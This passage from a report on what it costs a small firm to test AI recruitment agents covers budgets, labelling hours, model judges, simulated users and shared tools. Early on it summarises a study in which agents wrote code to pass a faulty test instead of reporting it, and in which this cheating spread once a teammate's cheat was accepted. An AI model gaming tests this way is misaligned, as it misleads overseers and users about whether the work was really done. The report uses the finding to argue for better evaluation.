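The firm might split Version B into three agents that work from a shared log, with one searching, one writing letters and one booking interviews. This doesn't have to make a run more expensive. Three agents that take ten steps each read 225,000 tokens in total, less than half of what one agent reads in 30 steps, because each has a shorter history. With caching, the cost is about the same either way.

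The extra expense comes from the additional situations the firm has to test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that an agent can behave well alone and badly in a team. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty automatic test that correct code would fail, and told them not to cheat the tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the problem, while a cheating agent wrote code to pass the faulty test.

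When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. Cheating rose to 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% among those that saw only honest work. The models and rules were the same in both settings.

Catching a cheat did not stop other agents from cheating. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all cheats but left them in the record, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one still cheated. A line stating that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. A warning in the team's chat worked well if it came before the system accepted the cheat, but 82% of agents still cheated if it came afterward.

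Agents also cheated without a bad example to follow. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone cheated at a similar rate when they received that sentence. Part of the apparent team effect therefore comes from the wording of the instructions, which a firm can test cheaply with one agent.

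These results may not carry over to recruitment. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the 17 experiments. Most of the 20,111 agents used a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

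Still, the result gives the firm a reason to test its agents together. Suppose the search agent looks up a candidate's medical history, the application accepts the resulting shortlist, and the other agents can see both facts in the log. A test of the letter-writing agent alone, with an empty log, would not show whether it uses the medical information in its letters. The firm would need to run its tasks with an empty log, with a log containing an accepted violation, and with a log containing a rejected one. That triples the bill for the full test, to about $4,000. For the margin of error, each team counts as one case, because agents that read the same log influence one another.

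### Errors that more runs cannot fix

A firm can pay for thousands of runs and still get a meaningless score, because repeating a test doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of the tasks involve an impossible request, such as changing a ticket that the airline doesn't allow anyone to change. The right response is to refuse and leave the database unchanged. An agent that never responds also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes.

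Such faults are common. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found that seven had faulty methods for judging outcomes. Seven also had faulty tasks, which an agent could pass without the skill being tested or could not pass even with it. Coding agents could score 100% on one benchmark without completing any tasks.

Version B's test could easily have the same flaw. The agent should not write to a candidate who has withdrawn, so an agent that has crashed could pass. The firm can find such cases at almost no cost by running a program that does nothing through the whole test and checking which tasks it passes. It can then change those tasks so that success produces a record, such as a note telling the recruiter that the candidate has withdrawn. Zhu and colleagues also recommend running a scripted solver that always takes the right steps, because any task it fails is broken.

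Other errors come from the setup around the agent. Kapoor and colleagues threw away τ-bench runs that had cost $1,000 after discovering that the benchmark's own scaffold had been showing agents some of the test tasks as worked examples. Scores can also be too low. Providers limit each customer's requests per minute, and a scaffold that does not retry a refused request records a wrong answer. On three of HAL's benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed.

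Kapoor and colleagues found the leaked examples by having a model read the records of the runs. They checked samples of its work by hand on three benchmarks and agreed with 87% to 100% of the problems it flagged. They did not measure how many problems it missed, because that would have meant reading long records in which the model had found nothing wrong.

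## How much human work testing takes

A full test of both versions costs the example firm about $1,350 in model fees and related charges. People must first agree on what counts as a correct answer and write the test cases, then read the failures afterwards. Their time costs far more than the model fees, and many teams skip much of this work.

### What teams do in practice

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had put agents in front of real users, and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main survey results come from the 86 respondents whose agents were live or in a pilot phase.

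Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test cases with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, watching the live product, and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. Of the other five teams, one wrote its set from scratch with expert labels, and four adapted existing material such as logs and support tickets. Regulated fields offer little public data to adapt, and two teams reported that collecting and labelling data took months. Another team gave each customer different tools and dialogue, so no single set would have suited all its customers.

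Human review was the most common method in the survey, at 74%, followed by model judges at 52%, though only 31 people answered that question. Much of this review happens after deployment, often with a user approving each of the agent's suggestions, which moves the work from the developer to the user. If Version B sent 50,000 letters a year and recruiters spent a minute approving each one, they would spend 833 hours a year on work that the example firm doesn't pay for.

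Pan and colleagues found their participants through professional networks, social media, a meetup, and UC Berkeley's events and courses. They interviewed only teams whose agents had reached real users. Firms outside these groups may well test less.

Testing looked no more formal in *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with 19 people working on products built on bought models. Six worked in organisations of 50 people or fewer. Twelve started with "vibe checks", trying the product informally and judging by feel. Fifteen consulted experts in the field, and three used a model judge. Some teams launched without any evaluation. The participants came from professional networks, social media and conferences, so people who already cared about testing were probably more likely to volunteer. Both studies date from 2025, and the use of model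 judges may have grown since.

### Agreeing on what is correct

Thirteen of the 19 practitioners had trouble defining what a good result was. One of them called a meeting to settle it and found that the designers, product managers and engineers were all talking about different things. They eventually chose to measure whether each answer was grounded in the customer's documents, partly because colleagues objected to that option least.

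Recruiters can disagree about a CV too. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) imitated this by having three AI models judge the same CVs, and their final verdicts differed on 39% of them. Human recruiters might disagree more or less often, but if two recruiters disagreed at that rate and the firm dropped every disputed CV as ambiguous, it would have to label about 630 to end up with 384. The remaining CVs would also be easier than those the product handles in use. The firm could instead have a third person settle each dispute, but that also takes time.

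### Writing and labelling cases

Few firms publish how long their test cases take to write, but researchers who build public tests often do. These tests are larger than a small firm needs because researchers use them to compare many models across a whole profession, so the time per case is a better guide for the example firm than the total time.

*ORCA* (2026) tests whether models can translate data-science code from one software library to another. It paid people with five to ten years of experience $24 an hour. A short case took about 20 minutes to write and 15 to check. A case covering a whole project took an hour and a half to write and an hour to check. The 1,800 cases took about 1,400 hours, or roughly $34,000 in pay.

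Office tasks can take longer. The agents in *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) have to find information and organise it in documents, and a person needs about three hours to produce one model answer. Booking an interview is a much smaller job, but for each of Version B's tasks somebody still has to invent a candidate, fill a calendar and a mailbox, and write a test of whether the agent succeeded.

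Evaluating medical AI can take a lot of expert work. HealthBench, OpenAI's public test of health advice, marks each answer against about 13 criteria that physicians wrote for that case. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted about 80 of its cases to the Japanese health system in *JHealthBench-L*. A model drafted the changes, but five specialists still went through the cases one by one, and two other physicians then reviewed each case. The specialists kept the model's proposal for 81% of the criteria.

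In accounting, auditors put a little over 1,100 hours into *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), covering its tasks, answers and marking schemes.

Reviewers' pay varies more than the time their work takes. For *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese test of legal advice, two reviewers with master's degrees in law earned $15 an hour, and undergraduates who drafted sample consultations earned $7. At the other extreme, 51 lawyers spent a total of 242 hours grading model outputs for *JudgmentBench* (2026). The paper valued their time at $125 an hour for lawyers from an annotation company and $1,000 an hour for those from partner law firms, for a total of about $48,500. The example firm needs recruiters, who cost less than law-firm lawyers but must know the job market in which its customers hire.

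### Reading failures and checking the judge

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, timed people grading agents' attempts to fix faults in METR's own software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that outside contractors took 8 minutes per attempt, while staff who maintained the software took 3.5. The staff also graded more consistently, with correlations between graders of 88% to 91%, compared with 50% to 60% for the contractors. The example firm's own staff are therefore probably the best people to review its application's failures, but reviewing takes time away from their work on the product.

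Even in 8 minutes, a person can only skim what Version B does. A 33,000-token record is about 22,000 words, which would take most people an hour and a half to read in full.

METR also paid people to do the test tasks so it could measure how long each one takes a human. It collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. METR's *Contractor Software Engineers* advertisement offered $100 an hour plus bonuses. At that rate, 2,529 hours would cost about $250,000 before bonuses. The example firm can skip this step because it only needs to know whether Version B booked the right interview.

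Seventeen of the 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had trouble turning test results into improvements. Finding a failure does not reveal its cause, which might be the instructions, the model, the retrieved documents or a combination of them. One practitioner described having to write a separate set of tests to find which of six interacting parts was at fault. Another could not get colleagues to say whether they would withdraw the product if it scored badly. A firm should agree on how it will respond to a bad score before it pays for any labels, or it may pay for a test that cannot affect its decision.

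When people mark a sample to check a model judge, two of them should mark each record independently, because the judge's agreement with a person is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of tasks from real occupations, an automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with each other. Each expert comparison took over an hour. Physicians in the Japanese study agreed on 76% of their judgements, even with detailed criteria.

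### Retesting when the model changes

The firm has to test more than once, because the provider eventually shuts down the model it rents. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, Opus 4.1 stopped working in August 2026, exactly a year after the date in its name. Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months, until 30 November, and Opus 4.5 will follow on 22 January 2027. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027, each about 16 months after its version date. A firm that adopts a model at release and keeps it until shutdown therefore has to switch models every 12 to 17 months, or sooner if it picks an older one.

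Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI normally gives at least six months for its main models and three for specialised variants, but it may give only two weeks' notice for a preview model. The dates can also be hard to establish. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer pointed out that one Google page gave a model's retirement date as 20 October 2026, while another listed none. Access through a different cloud service may explain the difference, and Anthropic warns that some of its partners also set their own schedules.

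A replacement model can require changes to the application before any test begins. For example, Anthropic's newer models reject requests that set the temperature to anything but its default, so a scaffold that sets another value will fail until somebody edits it. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed ran old models alongside new ones because upgrades had broken its agents. Most customers eventually lose that option when the provider retires the old model. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity so that a customer can keep using a model after its shutdown, but a large customer is more likely than a 20-person firm to find that worth paying for.

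The labels on the CVs remain valid when the model changes, so a retest needs less human work than the original test. But the new model will fail on different cases, and somebody has to read those failures. The firm also has to replace any cases its developers have used to adjust the instructions. The judge is usually a rented model too, and when its provider retires it, people have to check the new judge against their own marks.

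Providers can also shut down testing tools. OpenAI scheduled its Evals service to close on 30 November 2026 and directed users to a product called Promptfoo, so firms that had built their tests in Evals had to move those too.

### The example firm's budget

The budget below covers the first year for a firm that sells both versions. It supports every claim worked out earlier except the limit of 1 false promise in 10,000 tasks. The low and high cases rest on these assumptions:

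- **Labelling CVs.** In the low case, two recruiters spend ten minutes each on every pairing of a CV with an advertisement. The high case uses *ORCA*'s 35 minutes for a short case, which leaves time to settle disagreements.
- **Writing Version B's tasks.** Each takes one hour in the low case and, as with *ORCA*'s projects, two and a half hours in the high case.
- **Reading and marking.** Each record takes 3.5 or 8 minutes, as at METR. Each version fails a tenth of the time, and somebody reads every failure. Two people mark 200 records to check the judge.
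- **Retesting.** The firm retests once a year in the low case, when a provider retires its model, and four times in the high case, because it also upgrades early and changes its own instructions. For each retest it reads the failures, checks the judge again and replaces a tenth of the cases.

| Work in the first year | Low case, hours | High case, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on what is correct (four people for a day or a week) | 32 | 160 |
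| Labelling 3,070 CVs | 1,023 | 1,791 |
| Building the simulated office (one engineer for two or six weeks) | 80 | 240 |
| Writing and checking 384 tasks for Version B | 384 | 960 |
| Checking the model judge | 23 | 53 |
| Reading 614 failures | 36 | 82 |
| Retests | 200 | 1,641 |
| Total | 1,778 | 4,927 |

Labelling CVs takes the most time in both the low and high cases. Together with writing Version B's tasks, it accounts for 79% of the hours in the low case and 56% in the high case. Replacing test cases also takes up most of the hours spent on retests.

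If a full-time employee works 2,000 hours a year, the total is equivalent to between 0.9 and 2.5 full-time employees. This total excludes the engineering work to fix any problems the tests find.

The low case prices the work of the firm's own staff at $50 an hour, including taxes and benefits, or $100,000 a year each. The high case uses the $100 an hour that METR advertised for outside experts. Both rates are assumptions, not wage statistics, and the true rate could be higher. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR assumed $150 an hour for skilled engineering work in a later cost comparison.

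At $50 to $100 an hour, a labelled CV costs $17 to $58 and a Version B task costs $50 to $250. *Asymmetric Eval Economics*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, suggests $5,000 to build a set of 200 cases, or $25 each, and another $5,000 a year to maintain it. The post gives no data for these figures, and they look low given its own estimate that the work takes one engineer several weeks. Three weeks at $50 an hour would cost $6,000 before any expert labelled a case.

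The next table includes model fees and compares the first-year cost with payroll at $100,000 per employee. Version B also scores CVs, so its test includes everything in Version A's test.

| What the firm tests | First-year cost | Share of a 20-person payroll | Share of a 2,000-person payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A's agreement with recruiters only (384 CVs) | $9,000 to $50,000 | 0.4% to 2.5% | 0.004% to 0.025% |
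| Version A, with the comparison of suitable men and women (3,070 CVs) | $60,000 to $287,000 | 3% to 14% | 0.03% to 0.14% |
| Both versions, all claims | $92,000 to $500,000 | 5% to 25% | 0.05% to 0.25% |

Model fees and related charges make up only 1% to 3% of the firm's total in the bottom row, or about $2,700 in the low case and $6,800 in the high case.

The high figure combines every pessimistic assumption, including that outside experts cost twice as much as the firm's own staff. Using its own staff for the same hours would halve the figure to about $253,000, or 13% of payroll. But a 20-person firm may not have the right staff. Even at the faster rate, labelling 3,070 CVs would take one full-time recruiter six months, and the two independent verdicts assumed here require at least two recruiters.

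After the first year, only the retests remain, and costs fall to about $11,000 a year in the low case and $170,000 in the high case. Retests also have to meet the provider's deadline. Sixty days' notice gives one employee about 340 working hours, enough for the 200 hours of a low-case retest but not for the 410 hours of a high-case one. In the high case, the firm would have to take a second person off other work or switch models before the test was finished.

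The firm can cut its testing costs most easily by claiming less. Dropping the comparison of suitable men and women reduces the low-case cost of testing both versions from $92,000 to about $41,000, or 2% of payroll. The firm could still run the name-swap test, which needs almost no labour but catches only direct bias. A 2,000-person company selling the same products would also save $51,000 by dropping the comparison, but that is less than 0.03% of its payroll.

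## Experiments with cheaper ways of testing

Most research on cheaper testing focuses on reducing the number of questions a model has to answer. This lowers computing costs, which make up only 1% to 3% of the example firm's bill. Other research focuses on reducing human labour by having models grade outputs, write test cases or simulate users.

### Shorter question sets for comparing models

The largest savings come from public question sets that researchers use to compare language models. One of these comparisons, HELM, ranks models on 16 kinds of task with 65,000 examples. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) introduced a cheaper version, Flash-HELM, which stops testing clearly weak models early. A new model first answers a sample of size 20 and gets a provisional rank. Suppose it comes 30th, and a sample that small gives ranks reliable to within six places. The model can't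 be in the top 20, and few people care whether a poor model is 28th or 33rd, so its test ends there. Models that might rank higher go on to samples of 50, 200 and 1,000, then the full set.

On the shorter test, seven newer models ranked very close to where they did on the full test. Hugging Face says the shorter test takes 100 to 200 times less computing. It asks fewer questions of each kind, because dropping whole kinds of task made the ranking unreliable. So if the example firm has to shrink its own test, it should keep every type of job and use fewer CVs for each.

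Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, cut a set of 14,000 multiple-choice questions called MMLU to 100. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of the people who answer them from the same set of results. In its simplest form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(αθ − β)))

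Here θ is the model's ability, β is higher for harder questions, and α measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With α = 1 and β = 2, a model of ability 2 has a 50% chance and a model of ability 4 has an 88% chance. Polo and colleagues used a version with several abilities, since a model can be good at law and bad at algebra. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the answers of earlier models and use them to estimate α and β for every question. Polo and colleagues had results from 395 models and used three quarters of them for this step.
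2. Sort the questions into 100 groups with similar values, and keep the most typical question from each. Each question's weight is its group's share of the full set.
3. Give the new model these 100 questions, estimate its ability from the answers, and use the formula to predict how it would do on the other 13,900.
4. Combine the weighted score on the 100 questions with the predictions.

The estimates were off by about 2% on average, and by more than 4% for only one of the 99 models in one check.

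This accuracy depends on having results from many earlier models. In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared compression methods on 70 benchmarks, using results from only a few earlier models. On text benchmarks, the tinyBenchmarks method had an average error of 3.65 points, slightly worse than the 3.47 points for questions picked at random. The earlier models also have to resemble the new one. When *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) used weaker models to choose questions for stronger ones, random picking beat all but one of the other methods.

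### Tasks of middling difficulty for agents

Agent benchmarks are harder to shrink. They often have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, and each task requires a long run whose result can vary. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes keeping only the tasks of middling difficulty. In item response theory, the information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. That product is 0.25 for a task that agents pass half the time and 0.09 for one they pass 90% of the time.

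To apply the filter, a tester runs at least five to ten agents on the whole benchmark, calculates the share that passed each task, and keeps the tasks with a pass rate between 30% and 70%. Later agents attempt only those tasks. On seven benchmarks, the filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and left the agents' ranking nearly unchanged. Hugging Face estimates a 2- to 3.5-fold saving.

Ndzomga found that the best selection methods still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order when the history contained only agents with other scaffolds. However, their predictions of the actual scores became much less accurate.

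### Measuring one application instead of ranking many

A ranking helps a firm decide which of 30 models to rent, but the example firm has already chosen its model. It needs to know how often its own application fails on its customers' work. It also can't filter its 384 tasks by pass rate, because no other agents have attempted them. Ndzomga advises against the filter when a tester expects only a few agents or wants to make claims about absolute performance, and both apply to the firm.

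Even with a history, the filter would give the firm the wrong success rate. Suppose every agent completes the same 300 of the 384 tasks and completes the other 84 half the time. Version B's true success rate is 89%, but it would score about 50% on the 84 tasks that pass the filter.

Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, measured this problem on ten agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults for agents to fix. They used a fifth of the tasks to estimate each agent's score on the full set. The estimates were typically wrong by 12.6 points when they picked tasks with an adapted version of the middling-difficulty filter, and by 3.3 points when they picked tasks at random.

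The same study tested methods that need no earlier results. One sorts tasks into categories by features such as software project and length of description, then takes one task from each category in turn. Its typical error on SWE-bench Verified was 1.8 points. It cut the cost of testing one OpenAI agent from $225 to $47 and gave a score within 0.8 points of the agent's score on the full benchmark. But on a set of programming-contest problems, its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random picking.

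These errors measure the distance from the full benchmark's score, which is itself uncertain. The OpenAI agent solved 73% of the 500 tasks, which estimates its success rate on new tasks of the same kind with a margin of error of nearly 4 points. If the example firm ran only a random fifth of Version B's 384 tasks, it would save about $1,000 per test in model fees and related charges, but its margin of error would grow from 3 points to nearly 7.

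Choosing tasks makes more sense when the aim is to find faults. Asgari and colleagues had a model rate each task's difficulty, scoring factors such as the size of the change and the reasoning required separately, and ran the hardest fifth. On SWE-bench Verified, these 100 tasks typically produced 53 failures, compared with 27 for a random selection. Rating the tasks in all ten benchmarks cost $45.50. However, using the hard tasks to estimate the agents' overall scores gave an error of 26 points. The firm could use hard tasks while its developers are still fixing faults, and a random set for the figure it gives employers.

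### Model judges and their biases

A model judge can grade thousands of outputs for a few hundred dollars. In OpenAI's test of occupational tasks, the automated grader agreed with experts nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another. But model judges also have systematic biases. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) lists preferences for long answers, confident answers, answers in a particular position and the judge's own writing.

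Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 tended to rate an AI agent more generously than people did. They had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench and rate the agent afterwards, then asked GPT-5.1 to rate the same conversations. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than the people's by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall performance, but slightly lower for whether the agent had completed the task.

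Grading by code did not match people's judgement either. τ-bench passes an agent if the shop's or airline's database ends up in the right state. People considered the agent successful in 71% of the conversations that failed this check, and only partly successful or unsuccessful in 33% of those that passed. The people may sometimes have been wrong, since a customer can be happy with a refund that breaks the shop's rules. Some of the tasks also have known errors.

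A judge that usually agrees with people can still give the wrong result when comparing two versions of a product. Suppose people would reject 10 of 100 letters from the old Version B and 10 of 100 from the new one. The judge catches all ten bad letters from the old version but misses five from the new version because they are longer. It agrees with people on 195 of the 200 letters, but its grades show quality rising from 90% to 95%. Grading 2,000 letters would make this false improvement look more certain.

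In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, high scores on several common measures of agreement did not protect against false findings. The risk was highest when the scores were between 0.80 and 0.90, a level that researchers usually call "almost perfect". With pass-or-fail marks, better agreement reduced the risk but did not remove it.

### Correcting the judge with a few human marks

Prediction-powered inference, which *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced, assumes that the judge may be biased and measures the bias. The judge marks a large set of outputs. People and the judge both mark a small random set, and the average difference between their marks corrects the judge's result on the large set. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for pass-or-fail marks:

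corrected pass rate = p − (1/m) × Σ(judge's mark − human mark)

Here p is the judge's pass rate on the large set, m is the number of outputs that people also marked, and a mark is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

Suppose the judge marks 2,000 of Version B's letters and passes 92%. On 200 other letters, it passes 13 that people fail and fails 3 that people pass. It therefore overstates the pass rate by (13 − 3)/200, or 5 points, so the corrected pass rate is 87%.

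The standard error combines the uncertainty from both sets:

√( p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m )

Here n is the size of the large set, d is the share of the small set on which the judge and people disagree (16/200, or 0.08), and b is the bias (0.05). The margin of error is 4.0 points. With the 200 human marks alone it would be 4.7 points, and the firm would need about 267 human marks to reach 4.0 without the judge.

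A refinement called power tuning gives the judge less weight when its marks are less informative. According to Arawjo, the human marks are then worth this many times their number:

1 / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

N is the total number of outputs, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the human marks. In the example, ρ² is 0.36, so 200 human marks are as informative as about 297 would be without the judge. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The judge in the example is just below the 0.4 threshold, even though it agrees with people on 92% of letters. Because most letters are good, a judge that passed every letter would agree with people 87% of the time despite being useless.

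The method can also do worse than human marks alone. In one example from the original paper, a weak predictor raised the number of human marks needed from 35 to 40. People must mark a random sample, because a sample of difficult or suspicious cases would give the wrong correction. Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 human marks.

At a ρ² of 0.4, the gain is about 1.5 times. If the firm achieved that for its CVs, it could label about 2,050 instead of 3,070 and save between $17,000 and $59,000. It would also need about 10,000 unlabelled CVs for the judge to mark, and a judge that makes different mistakes from the product. If the same model scores the CVs and judges the scores, it will tend to mark its own errors as correct. Prediction-powered inference would still correct the result, but the judge's marks would be less informative, so the firm would save less.

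### Adaptive sampling

In adaptive sampling, the tester uses early results to choose what to check next. Some school exams work this way, giving harder questions to candidates who do well. Polo and colleagues tried it on MMLU and got more accurate estimates than with a fixed set of questions, but the method again depended on results from many earlier models.

The firm can use simpler forms without any history. When it tests Version B for false promises, for example, it can stop and fix the product at the first failure instead of finishing all 300 tasks. If the true rate is 2%, it will find the first false promise after about 50 tasks on average. It must not watch the success rate during a test and stop when the number looks good, because the usual margin of error would no longer apply.

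A judge can also direct people to the outputs most worth reading. Suppose it flags 60 of 2,000 letters as possible false promises. People read all 60 and find 20 real ones, then read a random 300 of the other 1,940 letters and find none. By the rule of three, fewer than about 1% of the unflagged letters, or about 19, contain a false promise. The overall rate is therefore between 1% and about 2%, and people have read 360 letters instead of 2,000.

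### AI-written test cases

A model can write a test case within seconds, including an invented candidate, a filled calendar and a CV. There is much less evidence on how well these cases match the ones human testers write. In the Japanese version of OpenAI's health test, specialists did not keep about a fifth of the marking criteria a model had proposed, so people still have to check every case.

For the data-science cases in *ORCA*, people spent about 40% of the time checking and the rest writing. If a model did all the writing for Version B's tasks and checking took no longer than before, the firm would save about 60% of the labour on them, or 230 to 576 hours. The saving would probably be smaller, since a model's draft may need more correction than a colleague's.

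Labels are a bigger problem than text. If a model writes a CV and also decides whether the candidate is suitable, the test only measures whether that model agrees with the one being tested. The firm can avoid this by deciding the answer first, for example by asking the model for the CV of a driver who lacks the licence the job requires. But such cases are usually clear-cut, and recruiters mostly disagree about borderline candidates.

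### Simulated users

Zhou and colleagues also tested how well models simulate users. They kept the agent and the 165 τ-bench tasks the same but replaced the 451 people with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but most general-purpose models inflated that rate, to as much as 77.8%.

The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and to complain less. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues told a model how real customers behave. Some aspects of its behavior improved, but it resembled people less overall.

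*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Changing the model that played the user changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. Testing with simulated users overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. It also revealed different failures from those people ran into. The simulated users were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

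This matters for Version B because its simulated candidates will answer promptly and in full sentences, while a real candidate may reply "cant do tues" and leave the agent to work out the rest. If the agent handles some dialects badly, a test with simulated candidates could miss the problem, and the firm would wrongly conclude that the agent treats everyone alike.

Models can also test usability. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) describes UXAgent, in which agents carry out tasks on web pages as users would, and AgentA/B, which compares two designs of a page using simulated users and can detect which is easier to use. This would help the firm choose between two layouts of the recruiter's screen more than it would help estimate how often Version B fails.

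### The work left to people

Zhou and colleagues recommend running most tests with simulated users and having people complete a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks from each area. If people played the candidate in 50 of Version B's tasks, at half an hour per task, the firm would need 25 hours of their time. The firm should recruit some people who write like its customers' less fluent applicants.

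People also have to decide what counts as a correct answer, label a random sample of CVs, check the model-written cases, and read enough failures to find their causes. If a judge saved a third of the CV labels and a model drafted all of Version B's tasks, the firm's first-year labour would fall from 1,778 hours to about 1,200 in the low case, and from 4,927 to about 3,750 in the high case. These reduced totals exclude the 25 hours with human candidates.

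## Shared tools, public test facilities and pooled results

Even with cheaper methods and the most optimistic assumptions, the example firm needs about 1,200 hours of human work in its first year. Other firms that build on bought models need much the same work, so in principle they could share it. The saving depends on which part they share. Most of the hours go into writing and labelling test cases, but much of the free help available is for other parts of the work.

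### Free test software

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, offers a free testing framework called Inspect. The tester supplies the cases and a grading rule. Inspect sends each case to the model or agent, runs the agent's tools in a container if necessary, applies the grader and keeps a readable record. AI Verify Foundation offers a free tool, Project Moonshot, to go with IMDA's guidelines.

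Such software saves an engineer from writing code to repeat runs and store results, but the engineer still has to build Version B's simulated office. The whole office accounts for only about 5% of the hours in the firm's budget, so free software could save at most $4,000 in the low case and $24,000 in the high case, and probably much less.

Connecting a test tool to the product can take longer than building the test environment. AI Verify Foundation's *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally* describes a test of a product much like Version B, which scores CVs and interviews candidates by chat. Configuration and integration took about 70 of the 220 hours that its developer, impress.ai, and the testing firm Asenion spent on the project. The chat feature worked only through a login session and had no interface for testing, so they had to write custom code to reach it. A firm still designing its product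 can avoid much of this work by including a testing interface from the start.

### Common test sets

MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, produces AILuminate, a set of prompts that test whether a model gives dangerous answers on subjects such as violent crime and self-harm. These hazards are similar for most products, so it makes sense to write the prompts once. Other languages need their own versions, and AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World Gen AI Systems* mentions a Chinese one, made with MLCommons and the National University of Singapore.

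The example firm's budget includes no prompts about violent crime, so using AILuminate would broaden its test without reducing the bill. AILuminate also doesn't measure whether Version A recognises a suitable warehouse manager.

Generic prompts also have to be adapted to each product. AI Verify Foundation's *Job Matching with Personalised Insights* describes a 2026 test of a feature on the jobs site JobStreet that tells candidates how well they match an advertisement. The testing firm, AIDX, already had a library of harmful content in 20 categories and ten attack methods. But the feature reads only a candidate's profile and an advertisement, so AIDX had to hide its prompts in the profiles of invented candidates. AIDX spent 40 working days on the project, including 10 on understanding the product's inputs and 15 on building the data sets.

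### Pooled results

Researchers often pay to run a benchmark on a model that somebody else has already tested. In an example from Hugging Face, an AI lab pays for a set of runs, an academic group repeats some of them, an auditor repeats others, and a journalist pays again to check the leaderboard. Evaluators usually publish only a final score, so the next team can't reuse the individual answers.

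The EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, has created a common file format called Every Eval Ever to make evaluation results easier to reuse. It comes with software that checks the files and converts logs from Inspect and other popular tools. Dozens of contributors have added results to a shared collection.

Using every result twice halves the cost of evaluation, while the best compression method for agent benchmarks cuts it by a factor of 2 to 3.5, according to Hugging Face's figures. For agents, these figures don't support Hugging Face's argument that using each result twice on the most expensive benchmarks would save more than all the compression methods combined. Reuse has a clear advantage only on benchmarks that train a new model as part of the test, where no general compression method works.

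The example firm could use pooled results to decide which models to try. It would still have to test its own product, because nobody else has run those models with its instructions, filters and customers' advertisements. Test runs are only a small part of what it spends on evaluation anyway.

Pooling also works better if testers use the same methods. Participants in Singapore's pilot wanted standards that would lead two testers to the same result for the same system. In April 2026, Singapore proposed an international standard for this, ISO/IEC 42119-8, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). It would cover benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

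### Singapore's pilot

A public programme can also help firms find people who know how to test. Between February and May 2025, Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 deployers with 16 testing firms. Some found each other, and AI Verify Foundation matched the rest. About half of the organisations were in Singapore, and the others were in eight other places, including Taiwan, Germany and the United States.

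Twelve of the applications were for the deployers' own staff and five were for outside users. Most summarised documents, extracted data or answered questions from a store of documents. Only three used a model to direct an agent's work.

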